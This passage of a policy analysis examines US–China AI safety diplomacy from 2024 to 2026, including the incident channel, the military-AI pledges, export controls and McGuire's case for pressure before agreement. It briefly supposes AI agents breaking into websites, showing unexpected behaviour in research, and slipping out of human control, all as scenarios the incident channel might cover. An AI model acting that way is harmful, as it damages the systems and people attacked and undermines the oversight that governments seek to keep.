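The Trump administration objects on two grounds. The first is competition. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and he has cited preserving American leadership as a reason to avoid new guardrails. The second is who makes the rules. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November that he opposed "any form of globalist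 regulation", according to VOA, but added that the technology needed watching.

An agreement that preserved the American lead would address the first objection but not the second. The administration might accept an informal understanding with Xi but reject a treaty with the same effect on the gap, especially one enforced by a new international body.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. McGuire complains that China sent diplomats and used the meeting to attack export controls. The newsletter Geopolitechs gives a broadly consistent account, but adds that the American side spoke at length about misuse of AI, including by China. A few months later, the United States hosted a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

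In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither country had much reason to want a machine in charge of that decision.

Official talks on AI safety then stalled until the spring of 2026. Geopolitechs attributes their return partly to Mythos, whose hacking abilities alarmed governments. On 24 April an American Treasury official said Trump and Xi would discuss AI in Beijing the following month. According to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said during the summit that the two countries would set up an AI safety protocol, and that they could hold such talks because the United States was "in the lead".

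In September, Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met in the United States shortly before Xi's state visit. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials also discussed tariffs and investment in the same round of talks.

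McGuire and Sheehan want to keep export controls out of safety talks, but the officials who handle AI risk through this mechanism also handle trade. They could easily link concessions on the two subjects, even if the safety agenda never mentioned chips, and such bargaining could narrow the gap.

After the state visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the dialogue would cover "AI-related risks and benefits" and hold its next round in November. The White House used almost the same words but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Stan points out that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident.

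The definition would also determine how much a rival could learn through the channel. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. A warning about such a break-in could give the time, the target and the agent's behaviour without explaining how the developer trained it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would also include accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research. Reports of these would be more useful for safety, but they could reveal what a laboratory was working on and which of its methods had failed.

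Triolo also thinks each government would first need a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents. China is better prepared for the channel than the United States in this respect, because it already requires such reports, while American requirements vary by state.

On 10 November Bessent addressed the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. In his prepared remarks, quoted by The Straits Times, he said that the two sides had agreed to create a direct alert channel and that "we also expect to exchange best practices" for testing models before release. Phoenix TV's Chinese-language report, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), presented both the channel and the exchange only as things the American side hoped for.

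Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions. China's foreign ministry said more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control and did not mention military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes similar wording from Xinhua. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

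Trump said that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards. When an interviewer asked what these would involve, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian report based on Reuters.

Published reports have not confirmed that the formal November round took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November and were still working out the agenda and participants. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as planned for November. No published result shows that officials exchanged testing methods. The Shenzhen summit was a separate meeting, so its statements don't count as results of this round.

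### What the two governments agreed and what changed hands

The public record contains several commitments but no known transfer of a safety method.

| Date | What officials announced | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | A way to check compliance |
| May 2026 | A planned AI safety protocol | Its terms |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | A definition of an incident |
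| 10 November 2026 | An expected exchange of testing practices | Confirmation that it took place |
| 19–20 November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions | A joint text and a way to check compliance |

None of these commitments limits the training of AI models. A government could keep them all and still develop AI at full speed, and breaking one would not directly help it build a better model, so the talks so far do not test the cheating argument. They also do not test whether shared safety methods help the follower, because there is no evidence that either side has shared any.

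The technology that changed hands was hardware, sold outside any safety agreement. But Bessent said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200 as China tried to build its own chips, according to TechRadar. Permission to buy chips is therefore a poor measure of how much compute China gains.

The talks have not visibly weakened export controls either. Days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including on computing power that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Easier Chinese access to American compute would have supported McGuire's fear, but policy moved the other way in these few months. A later trade deal could still reverse that.

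China has also kept some leverage, since it could limit exports of rare earths and other minerals that American industry needs. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new restrictions, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. If Washington relaxed its chip controls in response, trade pressure rather than the safety talks would have narrowed the gap, even though the same officials conducted both.

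The two countries could next discuss something closer to a real rule. In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that they discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If they agreed on equal waiting times, the lag between released models could stay the same, as in the earlier example. A common safety standard might still delay the leader more, because its newest models would be the first to have unfamiliar abilities.

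### McGuire's case for pressure before agreement

McGuire writes that a terrorist who used AI to make a biological weapon could threaten both the United States and China, and that dealing with this danger will eventually require cooperation. However, he thinks Beijing worries more about falling behind the United States than about such attacks. He expects China to refuse or break any limits that matter as long as it believes it can catch up and doesn't fear punishment for cheating.

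McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's calculation. Washington could loosen its chip controls and hope that a stronger China would act in good faith. It could wait for a crisis frightening enough to change Chinese priorities. Or it could close the gaps in its controls, extend the American lead to eighteen or twenty-four months, and negotiate from that position. McGuire rejects the first two options as gambles, one on Chinese goodwill and the other on a disaster.

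The third option rests on McGuire's view that if China were far behind, it would have little leverage in negotiations, would want even modest limits on American systems, and would fear being caught if it broke the limits on its own systems. He therefore advised Trump to create the conditions for a later agreement rather than seek one in Beijing. He would allow a dialogue in the meantime if it dealt only with safety.

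Some evidence supports his view that Beijing links safety with access to technology. In a joint statement, China and the Netherlands backed international governance of military AI and called for continued dialogue on export controls, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, which cites the South China Morning Post. The Dutch company ASML makes equipment for producing advanced chips. But the Dutch foreign minister opposed an American bill to tighten controls on such equipment, so the Netherlands also had a reason to raise the subject.

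McGuire uses Cold War history to explain why China might resist agreements. He writes that the United States and the Soviet Union made no real progress on nuclear arms control until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that Chinese leaders have had no comparable scare. This overstates the contrast, because the two powers had begun to cooperate before the crisis. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica, and both countries stopped nuclear testing from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. The crisis probably made the agreements of 1963 easier to reach.

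The timing of the 2026 talks fits McGuire's crisis path better than his pressure path. AI returned to the agenda soon after Mythos appeared, and the incident channel followed the attack on Hugging Face. The American lead was nowhere near eighteen months on most measures. But the summits would have taken place even without these events, and McGuire can fairly reply that such a channel requires far less of China than a limit on its models would. VOA reported that he told a panel September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

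He also underestimates how long it would take to lengthen the lag. A calendar lag can't grow by more than one month per month, so even if Chinese progress stopped completely, an eight-month lag would take ten months to reach eighteen. The table shows how long it would take if China slowed down but did not stop, assuming both sides then progressed at constant speeds.

| Chinese speed compared with American speed | Time to an 18-month lag | Time to a 24-month lag |
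|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 months | 16 months |
| Half | 20 months | 32 months |
| Three quarters | 40 months | 64 months |

During that time, neither country would be under an agreed limit. If dangerous systems arrive within two or three years, the lead may not be wide enough for McGuire's deal until it is too late to prevent the danger. He could answer that slower Chinese progress would itself improve safety because fewer states would have the strongest systems. That depends on whether one prefers a single power far ahead or two powers under a common limit.

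Washington might also lose interest in an agreement as its lead grows. McGuire's deal requires the United States to limit its own AI just when it has least to fear from China. Bessent treats the American lead as a reason to talk, but Trump has used it as a reason to avoid guardrails. Similarly, the leader in Stafford and Trager's model stops sharing when the follower is too far behind to threaten it.

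### How Chinese officials and scholars describe the talks

Chinese officials describe their position in terms of equal status. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said in September that China wanted a fair system of global AI governance centred on the United Nations and was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). At the dinner where Bessent spoke in November, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture, according to Phoenix TV. Diplomatic speeches routinely mention technology, though McGuire could take Xie's mention of it as a sign of what Beijing wants.

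The reference to the United Nations reflects a practical disagreement. Kratsios rejects global control, while some Chinese analysts fear that a private arrangement between the two superpowers would damage China's claim to speak for developing countries. The dialogue suits both governments partly because it commits them to little.

Geopolitechs gives a fuller account of Chinese experts' objections. Its author has taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries but doesn't name most of the experts, so the account is better evidence of the range of opinion than of government decisions. It reports that many Chinese experts ask why Washington should lead on AI safety when China has a broad set of AI rules and the United States has no comprehensive federal law. American experts reply that California's AI safety law and older consumer protection laws already apply. The two sides also mean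 different things by safety. Chinese participants mostly discuss content, copyright and access to chips, while Americans concentrate on catastrophes and loss of control.

Some Chinese observers think the United States proposes common guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure and restrictions when its lead is overwhelming. If they are right, a wider gap would make a fair agreement less likely because Washington would no longer feel a need for one. Bessent's remark in May that the United States could talk because it was ahead doesn't fit this pattern neatly, but it is unlikely to reassure them.

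Some Chinese experts also fear that Washington would use joint testing to spy on Chinese companies and obtain their data, because serious checks of an AI model may require access to its training data, parameters and code. Tests that use only a model's answers would protect those secrets but could miss a violation. McGuire fears that Beijing would use cooperation to obtain American technology, so both he and these experts would reject the inspections that a strong agreement needs.

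Chinese observers also doubt that an American promise would last. Congress or a later president could abandon an agreement after China had made concessions, or use information from inspections to accuse China of breaking it. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest between Trump and Xi that year, according to NDTV, but did not expect it to change America's decision to compete with China. Huang Jing of Shanghai International Studies University was more hopeful about military AI. He told the South China Morning Post that dialogue was necessary to keep its use under control, El Balad reports.

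Many Chinese analysts say that American safety proposals are hard to trust while Washington treats China as a rival and restricts its access to chips, so tighter controls could make China less cooperative. A follower with little chance of winning an open race may still refuse to pause, as in Roussel and colleagues' model.

McGuire's prediction could still hold for a rule that mainly limited the leader's most powerful systems. A distant follower might gladly accept such a rule, because it would give up little in exchange for protection. It would have much less reason to accept a rule that stopped its own progress while the leader kept its advantage. McGuire's strategy therefore depends on what the United States would agree to give up after widening its lead, and he says only that the limits on American AI could be modest.
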